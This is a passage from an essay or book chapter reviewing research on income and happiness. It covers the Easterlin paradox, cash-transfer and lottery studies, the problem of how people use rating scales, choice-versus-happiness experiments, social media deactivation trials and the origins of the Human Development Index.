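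For *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013), Stevenson and Wolfers used Gallup surveys from 155 countries in which people rated their lives on Cantril's ladder. They let the slope of the line change at a national product of $15,000 per head. If satisfaction levelled off there, the slope above that figure would be close to zero. In fact it was steeper above than below. Doubling a country's product went with a rise of about 0.17 standard deviations among the poorer countries and 0.46 among the richer ones. (A standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, is roughly two points on the ladder.)

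They then compared people within countries. In 98 countries, Gallup had interviewed at least 200 people with household incomes above $15,000 and at least 200 with incomes below it. The slope was steeper for the richer group in 61 of these countries and flatter in 37. The results did not support satiation any better when the dividing line was $8,000 or $25,000.

Their American example has little data on the highest incomes. In a Gallup poll from December 2007, 35 per cent of people with household incomes under $10,000 called themselves very happy, compared with 55 per cent of those on $50,000 to $75,000 and 83 per cent of those on $250,000 to $500,000. Everyone above $500,000 said they were very happy, but that group had only eight people and the $250,000 to $500,000 group only fifteen, so we can't learn much about millionaires from this poll.

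These results refute Lane's 2000 claim that income and well-being were no longer related in developed countries. They are consistent with his milder claim that income has declining marginal utility, since on a logarithmic curve each extra dollar adds less well-being than the one before.

### Feelings during the day

Higher income might raise people's ratings of their lives without making their days more enjoyable. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, examined more than 450,000 answers from a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents rated their lives and said whether they had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness during much of the previous day. Life ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of income. Daily feelings improved too, but only up to about $75,000 a year, the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000.

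In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) found no such plateau. He signalled people's phones at random moments and asked how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". He collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed Americans. Feelings rose with log income at almost the same rate up to $80,000 (a slope of 0.109) as above it (0.110).

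Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions had hidden the difference. Even among the poorest people in the earlier survey, over 70 per cent of answers about positive feelings were the best possible, so happier people had little room to score higher. His own participants had volunteered to be prompted by their phones, so they may not have been representative. He pointed out that their incomes closely matched the national distribution, and that their life satisfaction rose with income much as it does in representative surveys. This is reassuring, but a sample of people with jobs leaves out many of those for whom loneliness or illness matters most.

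Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They ranked the people in each income band from least to most happy and compared people at the same percentile across bands. At the 15th percentile of happiness, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all above it, with the slope falling from 1.90 to 0.34. At the 30th percentile, the slope fell only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th, it became steeper above $100,000.

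The plateau was real, but only among the least happy fifth or so. Kahneman and Deaton's questions identified miserable people well but did poorly at distinguishing contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that more money cannot relieve the misery of bereavement, heartbreak or clinical depression once someone earns $100,000. That is a plausible guess, but they compared different people with different incomes and did not track whether anyone stayed depressed after becoming richer.

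The overall effect is also small. The typical person in a household with an income of $250,000 was about 5 points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person in a household with $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, having roughly four times the income affected a day's feelings about as much as the day being on a weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

### One country over time

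Neither kind of evidence shows what happens when everyone in a country grows richer together. *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility* (Clark, Frijters and Shields, 2008) reports that real income per head in the United States nearly doubled between 1973 and 2004, while average happiness showed essentially no trend. Life satisfaction did not clearly rise in Britain, France, Germany or the Netherlands either, though it rose a little in Italy.

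They explain this with a model like Duesenberry's, except that people also care about their income apart from any comparison. Write *y* for a person's income and *y*\* for the income she compares it with. Leaving out work and family circumstances, her satisfaction is

*b*<sub>1</sub> ln(*y*) + *b*<sub>2</sub> ln(*y*/*y*\*).

Let *b*<sub>1</sub> be 0.1 and *b*<sub>2</sub> be 0.2. If only her income doubles, she gains 0.3 × ln 2, or 0.21 points. If everyone's income doubles, the second term stays the same and she gains only 0.07. A survey taken in one year would show a slope of 0.3, three times the slope when everyone's income grows together.

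Stevenson and Wolfers concluded in 2008 that comparisons with others matter less than this. They found that happiness had risen with economic growth within countries. They also found that people in rich countries are much more satisfied than people in poor ones. If people mainly compared themselves with their fellow citizens, they argued, this gap should not be large, because people in rich countries have rich neighbours too.

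Easterlin's side answers that the rich countries differ from poor ones in more than income. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, a review of the debate, points out that the countries of north-western Europe, which industrialised early, were also the first to protect workers and build a social safety net. Their citizens may be satisfied because of those policies. If so, people in a poor country that copied the growth but not the policies would not become as satisfied as expected.

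Easterlin wanted to settle the question by comparing long-run trends. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so over a few years it moves with income, even if it never rises above its old level. In *Critiquing the Paradox*, Easterlin (2021) complained that his critics kept using these short-run movements, or comparisons between people at one date, to refute a claim about long-run trends.

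Easterlin and O’Connor (2022), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the later review, proceeded in three steps:

1. They fitted a straight line through each country's average satisfaction over time, which gave its yearly change.
2. They calculated the country's average rate of economic growth between its first and last survey.
3. They tested whether countries with faster growth had larger yearly gains in satisfaction.

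They did this for 54 countries with surveys spanning 28 years on average, and again for 96 countries in Gallup's data, which spanned 14 years on average. The relation was not statistically significant in either case. An extra percentage point of growth was associated with a yearly gain in satisfaction of 0.001 points in the longer series and 0.002 points in the Gallup series. They note that at those rates, a country would need 1,000 or 500 years of the extra growth, respectively, to gain one point of satisfaction.

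### How much the flat trend rules out

The logarithmic relation also predicts that a one-point gain in satisfaction would take centuries, so the thousand-year figure is not conclusive evidence against it. An extra percentage point of growth adds about 0.01 to the logarithm of income each year. With a slope of 0.3, satisfaction rises by 0.003 points a year, and a one-point gain takes about 330 years. Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates amount to slopes of 0.1 and 0.2, which are somewhat lower than 0.3 but not obviously in conflict with it.

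O'Connor adds that even the largest estimate in their work implies that a country growing by an extra 1 per cent a year would wait about 100 years for a one-point gain in average satisfaction. He presents this as a sign of how little growth achieves. But one point is a large gain, and after a century the country would be only 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. The estimate implies a slope of about 1, which is steeper than most defenders of growth would claim.

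In the longer series, the estimate of 0.001 has a standard error of 0.002, so the data are compatible with any slope from about −0.3 to 0.5. That range includes both no effect and the modest effect in the table above. The data do count against a slope as steep as the one between countries, which was roughly 0.7 points on the ladder across all 155 countries in the 2013 paper. If growth alone produced that difference, Easterlin and O'Connor should have found a larger effect.

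The choice of countries also affects the answer. Easterlin and O'Connor left out 13 formerly communist countries whose surveys began only near the end of their economic collapse or after it. Income and satisfaction then rose quickly from a low point, so including these countries makes growth look more effective at raising satisfaction. Leaving them out is reasonable because a line fitted to a recovery does not show a long-run trend. The exclusion is also easier to defend because the 13 do not support the critics when compared with one another. Among them, too, faster growth did not go with faster gains in satisfaction.

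A few poor countries are harder for the critics to explain. O'Connor reports that income per head in Nigeria rose more than fivefold between 1990 and 2012. With a slope of 0.3, that should have raised life satisfaction by about half a point, but life satisfaction fell. In India, it stagnated despite rapid growth. If extra money does most for the poor, as Lane and nearly everybody else believed, its effect should have been visible in these countries. However, much of Nigeria's new income may never have reached most Nigerians, and a national average would not show this.

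O'Connor cites a study of 46 countries from 1981 to 2012 by Małgorzata Mikucka and colleagues, which found that life satisfaction was more likely to rise with growth where inequality was stable or falling and people continued to trust each other. This fits Lane's account better than a flat trend would, because if growth makes people happier in countries where social ties remain strong, its failure to do so elsewhere needs an explanation like his.

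### When people receive money by chance

People with high incomes may be more satisfied because cheerful, healthy people earn more. Lotteries and experiments avoid this problem because they give out money at random.

Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference showed no sign of fading. This is strong evidence against full hedonic adaptation, at least for satisfaction. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller, which is roughly the pattern Kahneman and Deaton found.

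Governments and charities have run many trials of cash payments in poorer countries. Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen (2022) combined 45 studies with about 117,000 participants. On average, the payments raised a combined measure of well-being and mental health by 0.10 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, after an average of two years. The gain is modest but seems to last, and many of the recipients were very poor.

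Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn (2022) also tested richer people. Two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in several countries. Recipients in the lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in the higher-income ones, though the researchers still detected a benefit at household incomes up to $123,000. A logarithmic relationship between income and happiness predicts this pattern.

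The American trial of $1,000 a month had more discouraging results. For three years, 1,000 adults on low incomes received that amount, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The larger payment added about 40 per cent to an average recipient's household income. In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), the economist Sarah Miller and colleagues found that recipients were much less stressed and had less trouble affording food in the first year, but that these gains soon disappeared. By the second year the researchers could rule out even very small improvements in mental health.

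Stress and mental health are different from life satisfaction. Even for life satisfaction, a slope of 0.3 implies that a 40 per cent rise in income would add only 0.1 points. The trial also began in late 2020, when the pandemic and emergency government payments were changing everybody's finances. Even so, the results would have surprised Lane. He thought that money stops helping once people escape poverty, and he would have expected it to help most of these recipients.

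None of these studies can settle the dispute about growth. A trial that pays one woman $1,000 a month does not change her neighbours' incomes, so her income also rises relative to theirs. In the model that Clark and colleagues use, her gain combines the effect of her own income (*b*<sub>1</sub>) with the effect of her relative income (*b*<sub>2</sub>), while growth that reaches everyone produces only the first.

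### Whether the answers can be averaged

All this evidence treats ratings as numbers that we can add up, as if the step from 5 to 6 were as large as the step from 8 to 9. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang challenged this in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Suppose that people can answer 1, 2 or 3. Everyone in group 1 answers 2. In group 2, half the people answer 1 and the other half answer 3. Both groups have an average of 2. But the answers only put people in order, so we could equally well give them other scores that rise in the same order:

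| Scores for the three answers | Average of group 1 | Average of group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 |

Group 2 is happier if the happiest people are far happier than the rest, but group 1 is happier if the difference is slight. We cannot tell from the answers how large the difference is.

This is the problem Hicks and Allen found with utility, and it affects the American trend, because whether happiness was "flat" depends on the scores chosen for the answers. In the earlier example, the very happy and not too happy shares of Americans both fell by four points, and the average stayed the same with scores of 1, 2 and 3. It would have fallen from 2.86 to 2.78 with scores of 1, 2 and 5, and risen from 2.01 to 2.03 with scores of 1, 2 and 2.5.

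Some comparisons between income groups don't depend on the scores we give each answer. In the 2007 Gallup poll, 42 per cent of people with incomes of $10,000 to $20,000 were very happy and 15 per cent were not too happy. Among people with incomes of $100,000 to $150,000, the shares were 60 per cent and zero. The richer group has more people in the top category and fewer in the bottom one, so its average is higher whatever scores we use. Bond and Lang objected that this doesn't prove the richer group is happier on average, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. The very happy people in the poorer group might be ecstatic, while those in the richer group only just qualify. That is logically possible, but nobody has offered a reason to believe it.

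The evidence that life satisfaction rises with income is much stronger than the evidence on how the gain changes as people get richer. Lane's claim that an extra dollar does less for the rich than for the poor compares the sizes of gains, so it requires every step on the life satisfaction scale to be equal. Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge this in a footnote. If the step from 8 to 9 is three times as large as the step from 5 to 6, money may do more for the rich than their survey answers suggest.

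In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) replied with evidence about behaviour. Across about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia, the lower people rated their satisfaction with their homes, jobs, partners and health, the more likely they were to later move house, change jobs, separate or go to hospital. The relation was roughly linear, and a single rating predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

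If people had used the numbers carelessly, or grouped very different feelings into one step, we would expect a more erratic relation. The regular relation does not prove that the steps are equal, because the chance of leaving a job may not rise evenly with misery. A man may put up with a dull job for years and leave when it becomes slightly worse. But a critic who makes this objection has to suppose that the unevenness in people's feelings and in their behaviour happens to cancel out in several parts of life and in three countries.

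Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued in 2020 that most standard results can be reversed only by assuming that people use the scale very unevenly. Their argument is convincing for differences as large as those between rich and poor. It is less convincing for a nearly flat trend, since even slight unevenness can turn a small rise into a small fall.

People may also use the same scale differently. To test this, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) had about 3,350 people rate things that were the same for everyone. They found substantial differences in scale use, some of which were correlated with age, income and other characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed some familiar results but not others.

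### Whether people change the scale as life improves

Easterlin's comparison of happiness with height already raised the possibility that people become happier but also rate their happiness more strictly. Suppose an American in 1955 and her granddaughter in 2005 both rate their lives at 7. The granddaughter may have adapted to her better circumstances and feel no better than her grandmother did. Or she may feel better but use a stricter standard, so that her well-being has risen although the surveys do not show it.

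The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik try to separate these possibilities in *Is it possible to raise national happiness?* (2026). They use old American surveys in which people rated both their current lives and their lives as they remembered them from some years earlier. In an invented example, the average rating is 6.5 in both 1970 and 1975, but people asked in 1975 rate their 1970 lives at only 6.0. On the scale they use in 1975, their lives have improved by half a point. Comparing the two surveys misses this improvement because the top of the scale now stands for a better life than it did in 1970.

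After correcting for this, Prati and Senik find that Americans' well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, roughly in line with income, health and education. If they are right, the most famous case of the paradox largely disappears.

But the correction depends on people's memories, which Prati and Senik had already shown to be unreliable. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), they compared what people remembered with what the same people had said at the time. Those who were happy now exaggerated how much their lives had improved, and those who were unhappy exaggerated how much their lives had got worse. Most Americans say they are fairly happy, so this bias could make every survey show an improvement that didn't happen. The corrected trend can be trusted only if a good part of the remembered improvement was real.

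O'Connor objects that national ratings do change and stay changed. In his data with Easterlin, most countries became more satisfied over long periods, and others became less so. If people always moved the scale to match their circumstances, no such trends would exist. The trends show that rescaling is incomplete, but some may still occur, and it may be greatest where life improves fastest, because people there see the largest changes in what is possible. In that case, the surveys would miss gains in the countries that grew most, and Easterlin and O'Connor would find no relation with growth even if one existed.

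Rescaling would give Sen another reason to distrust comparisons of satisfaction, since ratings would then understate both a country's progress out of poverty and the gap between its rich and poor. It would be more damaging to Lane's case against affluence, which relies on the ratings.

### Companionship and what is left of Lane's claim

The *World Happiness Report 2025*, part of an annual series based on Gallup's surveys, ranked the United States 24th in the world for life satisfaction, its lowest position so far. The country had ranked 11th in the first report, in 2012, and American incomes grew between the two reports. Easterlin and O'Connor followed developed countries in Gallup's data from 2005 to 2019 and found that ratings fell slightly on average while income per head rose by 1.7 per cent a year.

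The report also includes data on companionship. In 2023, about one American in four had eaten every meal alone the previous day, a share 53 per cent higher than in 2003. Worldwide, 19 per cent of young adults said they had nobody to count on for support, a 39 per cent increase since 2006. People who shared more meals were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference was similar in size to those associated with income.

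These figures are better evidence of a decline in companionship than Lane had in 2000. They do not show that the decline made Americans less satisfied, since unhappy people may avoid company, and politics, housing costs and the pandemic could also have lowered satisfaction in those years. They are even weaker evidence on whether markets caused the decline, since smartphones and later marriage would also lead people to eat alone.

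Evidence about daily feelings more directly supports Lane's view of what matters. Kahneman and Deaton found that income and education were more closely related to how people rated their lives, while loneliness and poor health were relatively better predictors of their daily feelings. They also found that low income made being alone more painful. A poor widow may therefore need money partly because she is lonely, which does not fit neatly with Lane's idea that people need income first and company later.

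So Lane was wrong that income stops mattering in rich countries, and the evidence from lottery winners suggests that people do not fully adapt to having more of it. He was right that it comes to matter very little, provided that the steps on the satisfaction scale are not wildly unequal. An effect that small is enough to support much of his advice. A lawyer on 100,000 who takes on extra work for another 10,000 can expect to gain about 0.03 points of satisfaction, and even a slight loss from seeing less of her friends would outweigh that. His further claim, that the growth of markets made people lonelier and so less happy, has gained some support from studies in which growth raises satisfaction only where trust does not decline. But those studies compare a few dozen countries that differ in many other ways, and the national trends Lane relied on are too small, and too sensitive to how people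 use the scale, to settle the question.

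## Do people choose what makes them happier? Experiments from 2012 to 2026

If extra income adds so little to well-paid lawyers' life satisfaction, it is odd that so many of them work late to earn it. An economist who takes people's choices as evidence of what makes them better off will doubt the surveys. A 2003 post on the economics site Econlib used this reasoning to dispute the claim that income above $20,000 does not raise happiness. It argued that even people with very high incomes choose to work, and that they would work less and enjoy more leisure if money did so little for them. It concluded that the income at which money's benefits fall off sharply must be much higher than $20,000.

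The conclusion about $20,000 was right, since later surveys found no such cut-off. But the argument assumes that people work mainly for the money, that they can choose their hours, and that they know what will make them happy and choose it. Lane would have rejected the argument because he thought that people enjoy work itself and often misjudge what will make them happy.

When people choose something that surveys suggest will not make them happier, there are three possible explanations. They may be making a mistake. They may be willing to give up some happiness for other things they want. Or the survey may not have measured part of what the choice does for them. To find out which explanation is right, researchers can ask the same people what they would choose and what they expect to make them happier.

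### More sleep or more pay

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people to imagine two jobs. One pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The other pays $140,000, but has unusual hours and leaves time for only six. People said which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life.

Because both answers are predictions, someone who overestimates how much she would enjoy the extra $60,000 will do so in both, and her answers will still agree. If she expects to be happier in the first job but would take the second, she must have some reason other than that mistake.

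The researchers put 13 such choices to 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University, though not every group saw every choice. On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83 per cent of the time. In the national sample, which answered only the question about jobs, 92 per cent did. Almost all the rest expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose the higher pay.

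The students' answers varied much more from one choice to another. These percentages leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way:

| First option or second option | Would choose the happier option | Would choose the first, but expect to be happier with the second | Would choose the second, but expect to be happier with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95 | 2 | 3 |
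| Visiting family or saving money | 83 | 5 | 12 |
| Better education or better social life | 75 | 22 | 3 |
| More sleep or more income | 75 | 1 | 23 |
| Interesting path or practical career | 62 | 3 | 35 |

The researchers included the fruit as a check, because they expected people to care only about which one they would enjoy. They based the choices about family, education and careers on decisions that other students had listed as important to them. More than a third of the Cornell students would take the practical career even though they expected to be happier following their interests. Expected happiness therefore predicts small choices very well, but predicts major life choices less well.

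To find out what else mattered, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. The students' own happiness was by far the best single predictor, explaining 38 per cent of the variation in their choices. The other eleven aspects together explained 21 per cent, and all twelve explained 41 per cent. For the career choice, though, happiness alone explained 24 per cent, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37 per cent.

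After happiness, the aspect with the most weight was a sense of purpose, followed by control over one's life, family happiness and social status. If we count only these, a student's leaning towards an option is roughly

0.46 × happiness + 0.12 × purpose + 0.08 × control + 0.08 × family + 0.06 × status,

where each term is the option's advantage in points on the students' rating scale. Suppose a practical career is 2 points worse for a student's happiness but 3 points better on each of the other four. The loss of happiness counts for 0.92 and the other gains for 1.02, so she will lean slightly towards the career.

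When the researchers asked the students about any choices they might have made against their own happiness, only 7 per cent called them a mistake and 23 per cent expected to regret them. Many explained that they were putting their families first, or putting long-term goals ahead of short-lived happiness. These answers support the view that people want things besides happiness, although a student who gives up happiness now for a successful career may expect the career to make her happy later.

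Weakness of will probably explains some of the rest. In 28 per cent of cases, people said they would choose one option but would want themselves to choose the other. Leaving out these cases did not change the main results. Asking both questions together also exaggerated the gap somewhat, because people may think they ought to answer them differently. When the researchers asked each person only one question, the average difference between the answers fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

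### Choosing a hospital

People who accept an imaginary job don't have to live with the choice. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the same four researchers surveyed 561 American medical students who had just made a real choice by ranking the hospitals where they wanted to train as residents. A national matching programme would use these rankings to place them. The students also predicted how happy and satisfied they would be at each hospital, and described features such as its prestige.

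The rankings and the predictions implied substantially different trade-offs among these features. This is stronger evidence than that from the imaginary jobs, because the students had visited hospitals, had thought hard about the decision, and would have to live with it for years.

Their predictions of life satisfaction matched their choices more closely than their predictions of day-to-day happiness did. The patients in Denver showed a similar pattern, choosing against their predicted life satisfaction in 11 per cent of cases and against their predicted happiness in 17 per cent. So part of the gap between choice and well-being depends on which question people are asked, but some gap remained whichever question was used.

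### What people would trade for happiness

The eleven aspects covered only some of what people might want. For *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012; journal version 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot took 136 aspects of well-being from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists, including Sen and Nussbaum. They asked roughly 4,600 Americans about these aspects in an internet survey.

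Each screen described two options that differed in between two and six aspects. One option might be "much higher" on the person's health, for example, and the other "somewhat higher" on her sense of purpose. The computer picked the aspects and the sizes of the differences at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each aspect influenced people's choices. If *w*<sub>j</sub> is a person's level of aspect *j*, a small change in her life alters her utility by about

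Δ*u* ≈ Σ<sub>j</sub> *b*<sub>j</sub> Δ*w*<sub>j</sub>,

where *b*<sub>j</sub> is the weight she gives to that aspect. Utility here is a number that represents her choices, as it was for Samuelson, but the things she chooses between are features of a life and not baskets of goods.

The overall well-being of the person and her family had the highest weight, 0.46, followed by family happiness, health, and being a good person who lives by her own values. Life satisfaction ranked 11th of the 108 main personal aspects. How much of the time people feel happy ranked 31st, and not feeling anxious, which the British government had begun to measure in its surveys, ranked 92nd.

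People also voted on imaginary national policies, and in those votes they gave freedom more weight. Freedom from corruption and abuse of power and the freedom to choose how to live ranked at or near the top, while economic growth ranked much lower. The voters seemed to agree with Sen that freedom matters apart from the happiness it brings.

But people gave a "slightly higher" rating about three-quarters as much influence as a "much higher" one. They seem to have paid more attention to which option was better on each aspect than to how much better it was. So the weights show which aspects people consider important, but are less reliable for estimating how much of one they would exchange for another.

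The results for status are also suspicious. Social status, power over others and a higher income than other people all had weights near or below zero, yet status had helped to predict what the Cornell students would choose. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people may have reported the preferences they would like to have. Someone may turn down status when a list names it, then take the more prestigious job. Their response to the list may be a better guide to what they value on reflection, but it will predict their behaviour less well.

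### Happiness as a response to news

Kimball and Willis offer a theory of how people could get more of what they want without feeling happier. They define happiness as how good a person feels at a given time, and divide it into two parts. One is *baseline mood*, which people want just as they want health or entertainment, and will sometimes give up for other things. The other is *elation*, a short-lived response to news about how well their lives are likely to go.

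As an illustration, we can assume that happiness follows the same pattern for the American who rated her life at 7 in 1955 and the granddaughter who gave the same rating in 2005. In this example, both women have a baseline mood of 7, and each woman's happiness rises by one point for each point by which her prospects turn out better than she expected.

| | Prospects she expected | Prospects after the year's news | Happiness |
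|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother, ordinary year | 50 | 50 | 7 |
| Granddaughter, ordinary year | 80 | 80 | 7 |
| Granddaughter, year of a promotion | 80 | 81 | 8 |
| Granddaughter, the year after | 81 | 81 | 7 |

The granddaughter has far better prospects but is no happier in an ordinary year, because she grew up expecting them. Her promotion makes her happier for a year, but its effect on her feelings then fades, although she still has the better job. The theory explains both hedonic adaptation and Easterlin's flat trend without assuming that people judge their feelings by a stricter standard than their grandparents did.

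It also depends on the claim that people get more of what they want than they did fifty years ago. Kimball and Willis think that few Americans would go back if they saw clearly what life had been like. They also point to migrants who leave close communities, where they have some standing, for very low status in a rich country. Few seem to regret it once their families have joined them. This is good evidence about the migrants but weaker evidence about other people, because those who would hate to leave home mostly stay there.

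Benjamin and colleagues tried a more direct test, asking students whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990. Most chose 1990 and expected to be happier for it. Among those who chose the year they expected would make them less happy, more chose 1990 than 1950. This fits the theory, but the students grew up with the internet and with more freedom for women, and they will judge 1950 by tastes they acquired in that world, so their grandparents might have chosen differently.

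The theory is hard to refute. It is compatible with Killingsworth's finding that feelings improve steadily with income, because money can also buy a better baseline mood, and richer people may have had good news more recently. A sharper test would follow people who learn of an improvement in their prospects before it affects how they live. If the theory is right, their happiness should jump when they hear the news and start to fade before the money arrives.

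On this view, fading pleasure does not show that a purchase was a mistake. Someone who buys an expensive car makes a mistake if she expects to enjoy it for years. But if she knows the pleasure will fade and still wants the car, perhaps because it will get her to work reliably, Kimball and Willis would accept her choice. They would also accept the choice of an ambitious person who knowingly gives up happiness and would do the same again. Lane would want to know where the ambition came from, which the theory does not explain.

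### Preferences and experiences

Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, distinguishes *preference utility*, the extent to which a person has realised her preferences, from *experience utility*, the quality of her mental states. A survey can measure one well and the other poorly. If a woman wants her brother to recover and he does so without her knowledge, she gains only preference utility, which questions about her feelings will not detect.

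Adler argues that surveys of happiness and life satisfaction are poor evidence of preference utility, partly because people want different things and use the rating scales differently. This matters when economists use the surveys to price things nobody sells. Suppose an extra $1,000 a year goes with 0.01 points more life satisfaction, and living away from airport noise goes with 0.05 points more. An economist would then value quiet at five times as much, or $5,000 a year. This may be a fair average, but some people hardly notice aircraft noise and others cannot sleep through it.

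The experiments with imaginary choices suggest that the price will also tend to overstate what people would pay. In all seven choices where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. If money counts twice as much in their choices as in their satisfaction, they would pay only $2,500 for the same quiet.

Survey answers also depend on what people are thinking about. In a 1988 experiment described by Kimball and Willis, psychologists asked students how satisfied they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The correlation between the answers was 0.1 when the life satisfaction question came first and 0.7 when the dating question came first. A student who has just counted her dates may judge her whole life by them, although she would weigh other things when making a real decision.

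Adler recommends learning what people prefer by asking them to choose between alternatives, as in the study of 136 aspects. Such questions have weaknesses, since people in that study paid little attention to amounts and may have hidden their interest in status. Questions about feelings measure experience better, but Adler thinks it highly controversial that well-being consists only of good experiences. He finds it more plausible that good experiences are one part of well-being. Even measuring that part requires us to decide, for instance, whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings belong on a single scale.

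### Paying people to leave Facebook

Unlike these studies, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, changed how some participants lived. The researchers recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 American elections and asked how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100 and the average was $180. The researchers then randomly chose some of the users who had asked for less than $102, paid them to deactivate their accounts, and compared them with the rest of that group.

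People who left gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 54th percentile. So people had demanded a substantial payment to give up something that was making them slightly less happy.

Some participants had probably misjudged Facebook or were using it out of habit. After the four weeks, those who had left used it less than the others, and the price they asked to stay off it for another four weeks was up to 14 per cent lower. If they had already known what life without Facebook was like, four weeks without it should not have lowered its value to them so much. But they still asked for at least 86 per cent as much, which suggests that they also wanted something from Facebook besides a better mood. For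 example, those who left knew less about the news, and keeping up with it may be worth some unhappiness to them.

The gain in well-being is also uncertain because everyone who left Facebook knew they had left. Someone who believes that social media is bad for her may report feeling better for that reason. The comparison also excluded people who asked for more than $102 to leave, and they may be the ones who get the most out of Facebook.

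Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and a much larger team repeated the experiment before the 2020 election and published the effects on mood in 2025. About 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users stayed off the platform, some for six weeks and the others for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who stayed off Facebook for six weeks and by 0.041 for those who stayed off Instagram. The larger study makes it more likely that the effect is real but small. With an effect this small, staying on the platform can be a reasonable choice even for people who don't care very much about news or friends.

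### When everyone else stays

In both experiments a person left while most of her friends stayed. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked what people would want if the others left too. They recruited more than 1,000 American college students and used real payments to find out how much they valued four weeks on TikTok or Instagram. First they asked how much a student would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. Then they asked how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for the participating students at her university to leave together, herself included. These are the averages among users:

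| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

Suppose that 1,000 students all have the average valuations of TikTok. Each stays because leaving alone would be as bad for her as losing $59, and she is right to stay, since she would miss the jokes and plans that her friends make there. An economist who adds up what each student would need to be paid to leave alone will conclude that TikTok is worth $59,000 to them. But by their own valuations, each would be $28 better off if all of them left, for a total gain of $28,000.

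The researchers measured only what people prefer, so this result does not depend on a happiness survey. It holds even if nobody is mistaken about her feelings or sacrifices happiness for another aim. But Samuelson's method reveals preferences only among options that a person could have taken, and no student can choose a university where nobody uses TikTok. Her decision to stay on TikTok shows what she prefers while the others are there, but not whether she would rather they all left.

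Real students differ, and the researchers estimate that about 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist. Many others would be worse off, so a ban would fail the Pareto principle, though it might pass Kaldor's compensation test. Four weeks without a platform may be a poor guide to a world in which it never existed, because people would have found other ways to keep in touch.

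A similar trap could explain why high earners keep working. If a law firm promotes whoever works the longest hours, a lawyer who goes home at six falls behind colleagues who stay until nine. The lawyers would therefore all stay until nine just to keep their place, even though they might all prefer that everyone went home at six for a little less pay.

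## Official measures of welfare, 1990 to 2026

A government can limit everyone's working hours, which no individual lawyer can do. To judge whether a limit would make people better off, officials need to know more than what each lawyer earns and chooses. Since 1990, public institutions have tried several measures of how well people live. Some draw substantially on Sen's work and count functionings, such as living a long life or having been to school. Others rely on people's ratings of their own lives, as Lane did.

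### One number to rival national product

In the summer of 1989 Mahbub ul Haq, a former finance minister of Pakistan, was planning an annual *Human Development Report* for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). He repeatedly telephoned Sen, a friend since they were students at Cambridge, to ask for help. Haq wanted the report to include a Human Development Index (HDI) combining life expectancy, education and income in one figure for each country.

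In his contribution to UNDP's *Human Development Report 1999*, Sen recalled that he had at first seen no reason for a report full of detailed tables to give prominence to such a crude index. Haq agreed that it was crude, but he thought people would look at the tables respectfully and then go back to national product whenever they wanted a single figure. He therefore wanted a number "of the same level of vulgarity" as national product that took more account of how people lived. Sen helped him to devise it, and later admitted that Haq had been right, because the index drew readers to the rest of the report.

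Haq also thought that judging progress by national product made poor countries too pessimistic. In his 1998 *Obituary* of Haq for The Independent, Sen quoted his friend's calculation from the 1960s that 20 more years of 5 per cent growth would only make India and Pakistan as rich per head as Egypt already was. A government could raise life expectancy and literacy much faster than it could raise income.

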